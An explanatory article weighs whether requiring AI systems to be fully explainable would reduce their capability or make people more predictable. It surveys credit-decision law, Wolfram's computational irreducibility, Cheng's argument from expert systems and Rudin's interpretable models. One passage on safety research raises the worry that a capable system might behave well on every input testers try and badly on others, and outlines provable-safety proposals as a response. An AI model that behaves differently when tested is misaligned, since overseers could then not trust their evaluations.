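# Whether requiring AI systems to be fully explainable costs capability and shapes human behaviour

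## What full explainability means and who asks for it

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can get an account of why a system produced its output. The issue grew with machine learning, in which systems derive rules from data instead of following rules written by engineers. Banks, employers, hospitals and governments now use such systems, and often even the builders cannot explain a particular answer. Legislators, ethicists and consumer groups have therefore asked for explanations, though they do not all ask for the same thing.

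Full explainability is the requirement that a complete, faithful and humanly understandable account exist for everything a system does. Someone refused a bank loan might ask for less than this. They might want to know whether an algorithm took part in the decision, which is a demand for notice, or why their application failed, which is a demand for reasons, such as too little income or two late payments. They would be demanding full explainability only if they wanted a complete account of the model, including how it treats every possible applicant.

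Critics claim that explanation requirements would leave only weak, brittle or shallow systems, and that they would push people to become more predictable and easier to control. Both are mostly arguments against full explainability, and neither is much of an objection to telling people that an AI system is being used.

### Why the numbers in a network do not explain it

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a loan model, the inputs are numbers such as income, existing debt and years since the applicant opened their first account. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer produces a single number, perhaps the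 estimated probability that the applicant will default.

Engineers choose how many layers and units there are, but training sets the weights. A program starts from random weights, runs past loans with known outcomes through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions fell from what happened:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here w is all the weights together, f_w is the network with those weights, x_i is the data on applicant i, y_i is whether that applicant repaid, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower L. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Developers train large language models in much the same way, except that the model predicts the next piece of a text and can have hundreds of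 billions of weights.

This procedure does not attach a meaning to any weight. Someone with the file could read every number, recompute the refusal by hand and still not know why the applicant failed. The effect of each weight depends on the others. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with their connections, every output stays the same. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, calls this the black box problem and attributes it to training, in which developers design the model and its learning environment but typically do not determine the individual values.

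An opaque model is one whose workings people cannot follow even when they can inspect every number in it. Publishing a secret model's code and weights would end the secrecy but not the opacity. Governments often buy decision tools from private vendors, and the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes how American public-records law fails to reach many of them, because the agency does not "control" the code or the vendor calls it a trade secret. The essay also warns that an individual's right to an explanation cannot replace public disclosure. A refused applicant may get a good explanation while the public still does not know which systems its government runs.

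### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable-by-design model avoids opacity because its builders constrain it in training so that people can read its computation. Lenders have long used scorecards of this kind, which need no separate explanation because the card is the model. A hypothetical scorecard might start every applicant at 600 points, subtract 40 for each recent late payment, add 25 for five years with the same employer, and approve anyone who reaches 560. An applicant with two late payments and five years with the same employer would score 545 and be rejected. With only one late payment, the same applicant would score 585 and be approved. Training still chooses the points, but it can use only a few of them and must combine them by simple addition.

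An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output, without changing the model. Feature-importance methods make small changes to the inputs in the applicant's file, record how the output changes, and rank the inputs by their effect. Counterfactual methods search for a small change to the file that would have turned the refusal into an approval. Many of these methods don't examine the network's internals.

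An explanation can sound plausible to the reader without being faithful to what the model computes. For example, a network might refuse a loan applicant because of a combination of postcode and short credit history, while the explanation method reports "low income", which tends to go along with both. A loan officer would probably accept that. But if the bank raised the income figure in the file, changed nothing else and got the same refusal, it would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

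Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one refusal, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Brookings reports a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Local methods were the most common, and participants described global ones as much harder to implement. Most of the organisations used the explanations internally, so their own engineers could check the model for mistakes. Few of the explanations reached the people affected by the decisions.

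Full explainability requires a global explanation that is complete, faithful and understandable. Each property is easy to achieve alone. A network's weight file is complete and faithful, but nobody can understand it. The explanation "two late payments" is understandable and may well be faithful, but it covers only one decision. Whether one explanation of a large network can have all three properties is partly a mathematical question, and there are impossibility proofs on it.

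### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lenders often buy credit scores from another firm. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that such a score itself counts as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

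Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears in the regulation's preamble but not in the article that grants the right. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy. The agency invoked trade secrecy and disclosed little, yet the information it sent CK indicated very good credit standing.

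A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what information the agency still had to give CK. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value given to CK on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores computed under the same rule for the six months before and after, so that CK could check the agency's answer. For a simple scoring formula, this information comes fairly close to a complete account.

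The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person to use. In the terms used above, the court asked for reasons, and thought completeness could make them harder to understand.

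The court did insist, though, that the agency explain the procedure "actually applied" to produce the result, which rules out a plausible but invented account. The judges also held that complex processing does not excuse a company from this duty. Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right to an explanation either. The company must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that favoured the secret as a rule.

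An opaque model could probably pass this test, at least for scoring. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender can find that out for any model by changing the income in the file and running the model again. The answer is faithful for that change because it is the model's own output, and the lender doesn't need to know what happens inside the network. A lender that cannot provide this information would have difficulty passing the test.

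The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken" from the organisation using the system. Unlike the GDPR's core case, this includes decisions that a human makes based on the system's output. The right is limited to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. High-risk uses include checks on individuals' creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

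The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. The Act as a whole became applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the accompanying duties, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. On the wording, the right has therefore applied since August 2026, but the classification it depends on will not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then there is no high-risk system for the right to cover. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum) gives the same two dates but does not address Article 86.

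The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation, although its GDPR duties would remain.

American credit law is older and in some respects more concrete. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards. The official commentary also requires the reasons to be faithful to the decision, which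 means they must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored and can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

Under the same commentary, the lender has to disclose little. It says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the person, so "length of residence" will do in place of "too short a period of residence". For scoring systems, it suggests ways to pick the reasons, such as choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the view that complex algorithms are not exempt and that a lender unable to give specific reasons may not use the model. A regulator can withdraw a circular, which is only guidance, but the duty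 to give reasons is in the statute and the regulation.

Each of these laws requires a local explanation, not full explainability. The GDPR and the American rules clearly require that explanation to be faithful.

### Who comes closest to asking for everything

Consumer groups want more than the present law clearly gives. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, asks that companies explain the main parameters, logic and factors behind a decision without waiting for a request. BEUC reads Article 86 in the light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and argues that an explanation should also let people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. Such an explanation would cover how the company built and ran the system as well as the single decision, but it would still fall some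 way short of a complete account of the model.

Statements of principle often use broader language. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) collects many of them to argue against them. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, wants individuals to have access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "intelligible machines". The writer James Bridle has proposed a new law of robotics under which any intelligent machine must be able to explain itself to humans, with no exception for trivial uses. Robbins doubts that the proponents of such principles mean to cover all AI, but points out that their wording either covers all of it or leaves the scope unclear. Even Bridle's law could be read as requiring only that machines give reasons on request.

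Some AI safety researchers want more explainability for a different reason. They worry about systems capable enough to do serious damage, which might behave well on every input that testers try and badly on others. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that the only path to safely controlled general AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. They expected AI tools to help extract what a neural network has learned and to produce the proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a related scheme that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable guarantee that the AI system meets the specification within that model.

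A rule that nobody may deploy a powerful system without such a guarantee would be stricter than any of the laws above, but it would not require full explainability. Verification gives certainty about chosen properties and can leave the rest of the system as opaque as before. For example, a lender might prove that its model never lowers a score when income rises and everything else stays the same. The proof would hold for every possible applicant, but it would not tell a refused applicant why the application failed. People can also rely on a proof without understanding it, since a simple program can check it line by line.

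Full explainability is therefore mostly an extreme case that some broad principles imply but hardly anyone has drafted as a rule. It is still worth examining because there is no sharp boundary between giving reasons for a decision and giving a full account of how the system works. Applicants who compare enough individual explanations can begin to work out the rule behind them, and Brookings lists the copying of proprietary models among the risks of explanation.

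### The two disputed claims

Capability means how well a system does its task, measured by accuracy, benchmark scores or prediction loss (how badly a language model predicts text). The capability claim is that, for important tasks, the best possible fully explainable system would perform much worse than the best possible system of any kind with the same resources. The explainable system cannot perform better, since fully explainable systems are a subset of all systems. Results in practice may differ, because a team that can read its model may catch errors that another team would miss.

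"Weak, brittle or shallow" combines three separate failings. A weak system does its task badly. A brittle one fails when inputs change slightly or differ from its training data. A shallow one captures only the part of a task that is easily put into words. A scorecard might be less accurate than a neural network in an ordinary year but hold up better in a recession, which would make it weaker but less brittle.

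The claim about behaviour also has two parts, which its supporters tend to treat as one. The first is that full explainability makes people more predictable, meaning that an observer can forecast their actions more accurately. The second is that it makes them more controllable, meaning that whoever sets the rule can move their behaviour in a chosen direction. The usual argument for both is that people who know exactly how a system judges them will adjust to it, sometimes by gaming the rule.

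The ability to predict behaviour and the ability to control it can each increase without the other. A transport planner can forecast the morning rush very well and have almost no power to shift it. A lender that announces a heavier penalty for late payments may reduce them across its customers without getting any better at predicting which customers will pay late next month.

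## The view that full explainability would cost capability

The most developed argument that full explainability would reduce capability comes from Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer who created Mathematica. Wolfram argues that some processes cannot be described by any shortcut, that machine learning gets much of its power from them, and that a system people could fully understand could not use them. The policy writer Dean Ball has used this argument against explainability rules. Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University draws a stronger conclusion from the history of AI.

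### Processes with no shortcut

Many calculations have shortcuts, such as multiplying 3 by a million instead of adding it a million times. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so learning its outcome takes about as much work as running it. In the Wolfram Institute's *Charting a Course for “Complexity”*, Wolfram recalls having the idea by 1985, from studying very simple programs.

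Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30. It is a cellular automaton, a program that colours a row of cells and then keeps adding rows below it by one fixed rule. Each cell in rule 30 is black (1) or white (0), and its colour depends on three cells in the row above, the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, and anyone can work out the next rows by hand.

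The middle column of the Rule 30 pattern looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones in its first billion. The obvious way to find the nth cell is to run the rule for n rows, which takes on the order of n² cell updates. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether any method can do it in fewer than about n steps. The irreducibility of Rule 30, the best-known example, was therefore a conjecture, supported by the failure to find a shortcut in decades. Even whether the column ever repeats is unproved, according to *Rule 30*, an undated explainer on the site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

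Irreducibility limits prediction more directly than it limits explanation. The one-line formula for rule 30 is a complete, faithful and understandable account of how it works, but it gives no quick way to find the billionth cell. It may also be impossible to give a general reason why the pattern comes out as it does, which is the kind of explanation Wolfram has in mind. Both kinds of explanation are harder for a large neural network, because its mechanism alone consists of billions of numbers.

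### What Wolfram found in small learning systems

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram built learning systems much simpler than neural networks to see what training does. One was a grid of cells like the automaton above, except that each position could follow either of two rules. The goal was a pattern that died out after exactly 50 rows. The training program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This crude procedure reached the goal easily. Different runs found different solutions, and most looked like tangles that happened to last 50 rows.

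Wolfram compares the result of training to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. Training keeps a computation because it works, whether or not it would make sense to a person, so there is no particular reason to expect a short explanation of it. Requiring that people understand the result would confine training to computations that have shortcuts. Wolfram doubts that machine learning could have had its successes under that constraint.

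Wolfram restated the trade-off in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026). If people could completely foresee what a program would do, they could write down the answers without running it, so any program worth running must do some things they can't foresee. One example is a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with only four internal states. It correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

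The general argument is weaker than the example. People understand multiplication and still use calculators, because calculators are faster. They can't tell what the product of two ten-digit numbers will be without working it out, but they know the rule that produces it and can check any step. A program can be fully understood and still be worth running because its answers would take a lot of work to produce by hand.

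Wolfram also says that every irreducible process contains "pockets of reducibility", which are features that do have shortcuts. For example, physicists can state laws for a gas's pressure and temperature even though nobody can track every molecule. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* includes an automaton that turns a block of n cells into a block of 2n through a complicated, random-looking pattern. Wolfram shows that the edge of the pattern can never move outwards and that the cells inside it can never die out by themselves, which is enough to guarantee that the machine always doubles its input. Someone who cared only about the doubling would need no further explanation. As Wolfram says, it is an open question whether the pockets in a large network cover the behaviour that people care about.

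A person can solve the task in the 50-row experiment simply, by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right position. Random changes normally miss this solution. The understandable system and the tangled one both last exactly 50 rows, so on this task the understandable system is just as capable. The experiment is good evidence that training tends to produce tangled systems, but it provides no evidence that they perform better. Wolfram could fairly reply that this task was easy enough to solve by hand, which nobody has managed for translation or face recognition. The dispute is then about which tasks have simple solutions and whether anyone can find them.

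### From the theory to policy

Soon after Wolfram's 2024 essay appeared, Dean Ball applied it to regulation in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. A group of US senators had suggested in a policy roadmap that opaque AI may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Ball replied that neural networks are emergent orders, organised systems that nobody designed. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets, and Ball extends it to crystals, evolution and brains. A network's useful structure comes from a long search for whatever works. Ball expects part of that structure to have no rational explanation, and concludes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well."

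The lack of a designer by itself is not much reason to think a system cannot be explained. Crystals form and hearts evolved without one, but physicists can explain in detail why table salt forms cubes, and biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood.

Ball has a better argument, that the compression making a network hard to read also makes it intelligent. A network has to store far more facts and concepts than it has units, so it packs several into the same unit. A network large enough to give every piece of information its own unit would be easier to read, but Ball thinks it would only mirror its training data.

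However, a network can stay compressed if people can unpack it afterwards. Ball reports that researchers were doing this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to pull apart overlapping concepts. Within a few months they had found tens of millions of concepts in current language models, and Ball admits that the method worked better than expected. Ball praises this research, thinks engineers will make networks fairly predictable, and says only that there would seem to be a trade-off if Wolfram is right. Because the objection is to perfect explainability, it is a weak argument against the GDPR or American credit law, which require reasons for individual decisions.

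The technology writer David Weinberger made a related argument in *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018). As Quartz reported from the longer version, he argued that people build models with few enough variables for a human mind to follow, but machine learning doesn't have that limit. A medical model might predict illness from thousands of weak signals. If its builders removed signals until a doctor could follow the model, it would lose some accuracy.

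This warning applies to models designed to be interpretable, whose builders do have to simplify, but not to explanations produced after the fact, which leave the model unchanged. A hospital's model could keep using thousands of signals while the doctor gets a short summary for each patient. The summary would be incomplete and perhaps unfaithful to the model, so the hospital would face the choice Weinberger describes only if the law required a complete and faithful account.

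Weinberger wanted regulators to focus on what a system is optimised for. The public can decide whether self-driving cars should put safety ahead of speed, and regulators can check accident figures, without anyone understanding the network. That would give people a say over a system's aims, but a refused loan applicant still wouldn't learn why they were turned down.

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody can fully explain why. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that medicine already depends on many opaque decisions of this sort, and that checking whether a method works can matter more than explaining how. London accepts that the most powerful machine learning methods often gain accuracy by giving up explainability. His argument is therefore about what to do if explainability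 reduces accuracy, and is not independent evidence that it does.

It is also easier to be confident in lithium than in a diagnostic model, because lithium is the same substance in every hospital, while a model trained on one hospital's scans may be used with different scanners and patients in the next. Models therefore need to be retested more often than drugs, and an explanation could help doctors notice when the old results no longer apply.

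Some authors have gone further than London and called a preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate systems could lead to deaths. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard reply that preferring accuracy over interpretability may itself be a lethal prejudice. A diagnosis helps only if the doctor interprets it correctly and the patient accepts it, so a slightly less accurate system that people understand could leave patients healthier.

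### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Ball, Weinberger and London all accept that partial explanations can be useful. Cheng (2026) agrees in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, but claims that the valuable capabilities of a large language model (LLM) are exactly the ones nobody can explain.

The argument starts from expert systems, which Cheng describes as the dominant approach to AI in the 1980s. Developers interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as IF-THEN rules, and had a computer apply the rules. A medical system might contain the rule "IF the patient has a fever AND a stiff neck, THEN suspect meningitis". Such a system can explain its conclusions by listing the rules it used. According to Cheng, expert systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach because developers could extract only the most regular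 part of what specialists knew.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the difficulty in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Such knowledge is called tacit. Most people can ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's face without being able to state a rule that would let someone else do it. An interviewer who asks specialists for rules gets only the part of their knowledge that they can put into words. Training on examples doesn't require anyone to put the knowledge into words, which would help explain why language models succeeded where expert systems had stalled.

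Cheng turns this history into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the second step.

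Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are exactly those that no set of readable rules can capture. An essay on the blog Ribbonfarm anticipated this idea in March 2018, arguing that a full explanation people could follow would be a simpler version of the algorithm, and that nobody needs an AI they can reduce to pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. But if a short, readable program did everything the AI did, people would switch to it and gain understanding without losing any capability.

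### Whether hand-written rules show the limit of readable ones

Cheng uses "expert system" to mean any possible set of readable rules in the third step, but only the systems people built in the fourth, since only those have a history. The failures of the 1980s show that rules written down from interviews were too weak. To complete the proof, Cheng would need to show that every set of readable rules is too weak, including those no specialist could have dictated.

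Rules can come from analysing a trained network as well as from asking experts. A bank that interviewed its loan officers might collect 50 rules, while a program that analysed a trained network might produce 50,000, including patterns no loan officer had noticed. Polanyi's point concerns the limits of what people can report about their own skills. It has little bearing on what someone else could learn by examining a system from outside, especially one whose internal numbers can all be measured.

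The list of arithmetic steps that a computer carries out to run a language model is literally a complete set of rules for that model. It is exactly as capable as the model because it is the model. Each step is readable, but the full list, like the weight file, is far too long for anyone to follow. Cheng's argument therefore has to depend on the word "readable", and so on how long a description can get before people stop understanding it.

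Cheng rejects this reading and says the obstacle is structural rather than a matter of length. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, which depends on the earlier angle of the wrist. Cheng argues that no number of separate IF-THEN rules could capture the skill, because each quantity varies smoothly and depends on all the others.

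This argument has two problems. First, mutual dependence doesn't prevent a short, readable description. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, yet it describes planets that all pull on one another continuously. Second, a language model isn't continuous in the sense Cheng needs, because computers store every weight with a limited number of digits. When Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to a set of discrete levels, the network still computed roughly the right function. The remaining obstacle is the length of the description, which is the explanation Cheng set out to replace.

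Long descriptions can still be useful if they come in layers. No engineer understands every line of a large operating system, but its builders divide it into parts, document what each part does, and can trace a fault to a single line. An explanation of a neural network might work similarly, with a short summary followed by more detail for anyone who wants to check it. This would satisfy a requirement that people be able to understand any part of the system, but not that one person understand all of it at once. Nobody has shown that a large network divides up this neatly, and the summary can cover only so much because theorems limit how short an accurate explanation can be.

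Some of the length would come from the complexity of the world rather than from the network. In a comment under the online essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, one reader asks where a hand-written AI would store the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote in every such fact, the code would be enormous. If the AI learned the facts itself, it would end up complicated even if its learning procedure were simple. The reader concludes that either version would be inscrutable, but this is only partly convincing. An encyclopedia is also very long because the world is complicated, and people can still look up and read any entry. A network becomes opaque when its facts overlap and interact in ways that can't be looked up like entries.

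### Unexplained and unexplainable

Cheng's title calls the valuable capabilities "unexplainable", but the historical evidence shows at most that people have not explained them so far. The digits of π show why the difference matters. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed nobody could compute the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method that still took at least about n steps but did not require the earlier digits.

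Others who hold this view are more careful on this point. Wolfram (2026), in *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, writes that language models represent mathematical ideas in a way that "we don't yet scientifically understand". Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, grants that something can be inexplicable merely because nobody has found the explanation, but still thinks that some models are complex because the world they describe is complex. Weinberger treats explanations as tools that need only be accurate enough for the job.

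Cheng does offer reasons to think that the gap is permanent, by trying to block three ways in which help might arrive:

- A language model can't explain itself, Cheng argues, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem is about proof. It says that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. It doesn't prevent a program from producing a complete description of itself, and programmers routinely write short programs that print their own code.
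- A larger system could explain a smaller one, but Cheng objects that somebody would then have to explain the larger system. That would matter only if people had to trust the larger system. They could instead test its explanation against the smaller model, by using it to predict what the model will do on new inputs.
- People and models working together would also fail, according to Cheng, because the human brain can't fully explain itself either. But the task is to explain the network, and doctors explain kidneys without having a complete theory of their own brains.

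Even if language models could not be fully explained, the part that is valuable would not have to be the part that is unexplainable. Language models make errors that nobody can explain, and those errors have no value. Cheng also cites research by Chris Olah and colleagues that identified features and circuits inside neural networks, and credits it with scientific and safety value. If even one of those circuits does something useful that no expert system could do, then something valuable is at least partly explained, and the two parts are not the same. Cheng's argument supports only the more modest claim that rules dictated by specialists miss much of what makes language models useful.

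### Resisting explanation and losing capability

People who hold this view tend to conflate two claims. The first is that the systems training produces are usually not fully explainable. The second is that the most capable fully explainable system a developer could build would be much less capable than the best system of any kind it could build with the same resources.

The first can be true without the second. In Wolfram's 50-row task, training landed outside F almost every time, yet A(F) and A(S) were equal because a simple solution existed. A full explainability rule can also reduce the capability available to people even if every model can eventually be explained. If engineers needed ten years to explain each model, the rule would keep people ten years behind the newest models.

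These writers have much better evidence that AI systems are hard to explain than that requiring them to be explainable would reduce their capability. Wolfram shows the difficulty in small systems, and Ball describes how little of a large network researchers had decoded. As evidence of lost capability, Wolfram offers an informal observation that attempts to make language models predictable or understandable usually seem to weaken them, and Cheng relies on the record of the 1980s. A direct test would be to train two models with the same resources, require one of them to be readable, and compare the results. Researchers have since done this with language models.

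However, if models resist explanation, a law could reduce the capability available to people. If legislators demanded full explanations next year, developers would have to withdraw every model that nobody could explain, and people would have to use what was left. A lender with a good scorecard might lose little, but a translation service would probably lose a lot, because handwritten rules capture so little of how people use language. The service could bring its model back once somebody worked out how it operates, but if Cheng is right that nobody can, the loss would be permanent.

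## The view that opacity is not needed for accuracy

Wolfram, Ball and Cheng expect understandable systems to be less capable, but none of them trained readable and opaque models on the same data and compared the results. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made many such comparisons, mostly for decisions about credit, crime and health. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year, she called it a myth that accuracy requires giving up interpretability.

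Her claim is mainly about tabular data, such as a table with one row for each loan applicant and one column for each fact about them. She wrote that when the columns carry meaningful information, complicated models are often no more accurate than much simpler ones. She accepted that some high-stakes task might need a completely opaque model, but she had not come across such a task.

The opposite belief was common. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA illustrated it in a call for proposals on explainable AI, with a chart in which accuracy falls steadily as explainability rises. Rudin pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

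### Predicting arrests and loan defaults

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether police will arrest someone again after release. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS learned a much shorter model from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
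- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two models had similar error rates, both for people they wrongly flagged and for people they wrongly cleared. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the amount of accuracy worth giving up for a list that is one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing errors by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, but the program uses theorems to discard most of them and found the best list in under a minute. Because a computer learned these rules from records, Cheng's evidence about expert systems has little bearing on them.

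The comparison is weaker evidence against opaque models than it seems, because COMPAS is secret rather than opaque. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. A court would apparently gain no accuracy by buying the secret tool, but the result doesn't show how accurate the four lines would be compared with a neural network.

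Credit scoring provides a better test. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a competition with Google and several universities. Entrants had to build an opaque model that predicted which borrowers would default, and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable model instead and won a prize.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of model on the competition data, which has 23 facts about each borrower. Some of their results are below. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ± figures show how much AUC varied across ten test sets.

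| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.697 ± 0.017 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the earlier ones) | 0.723 ± 0.024 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 0.722 ± 0.022 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the facts) | 0.731 ± 0.023 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 ± 0.020 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |

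The last model is the readable one. It groups related facts, such as those about late payments, scores each group and combines the scores. It performed best, but its lead over the neural network is smaller than the variation between test sets, so it is reasonable to treat them as tied. A single decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, also reached about 72% with only seven possible endpoints, and a computer found it in 8.1 seconds.

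These models are equally accurate but use the data differently. When the researchers scrambled one column, an outside risk estimate, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for a refusal, with each explanation faithful to the lender's own model. That model is not necessarily the best guide to what makes the applicant a risk.

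In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". Bruce Hoadley of FICO replied that a large scorecard there had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that it is the norm, and that the simple models of the time misled Breiman. In a linear model, for example, the risk of reoffending has to change by the same amount with every year of age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. Computers in 1984 were also too slow to search for the best decision tree, so the standard program chose one question at a time and often produced a poor tree.

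### Why after-the-fact explanations must sometimes be wrong

Rudin thinks the common response to an opaque model, adding an explanation to it, is a mistake. If a simple explanation matched the model on every input, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that can't replace the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. For example, an explanation that agrees with a lender's model 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether it is wrong about them.

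An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history.

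The argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, so it counts against using an after-the-fact explanation to achieve full explainability. It doesn't rule out telling applicants how different data would have changed the result, which may be a sufficient explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

An explanation can be both short and exact even when the model is very long. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. Few people would read the whole list, but a refused applicant needs to see only one condition that they met.

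### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation of why readable models do so well starts from the fact that very different models often tie. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ }

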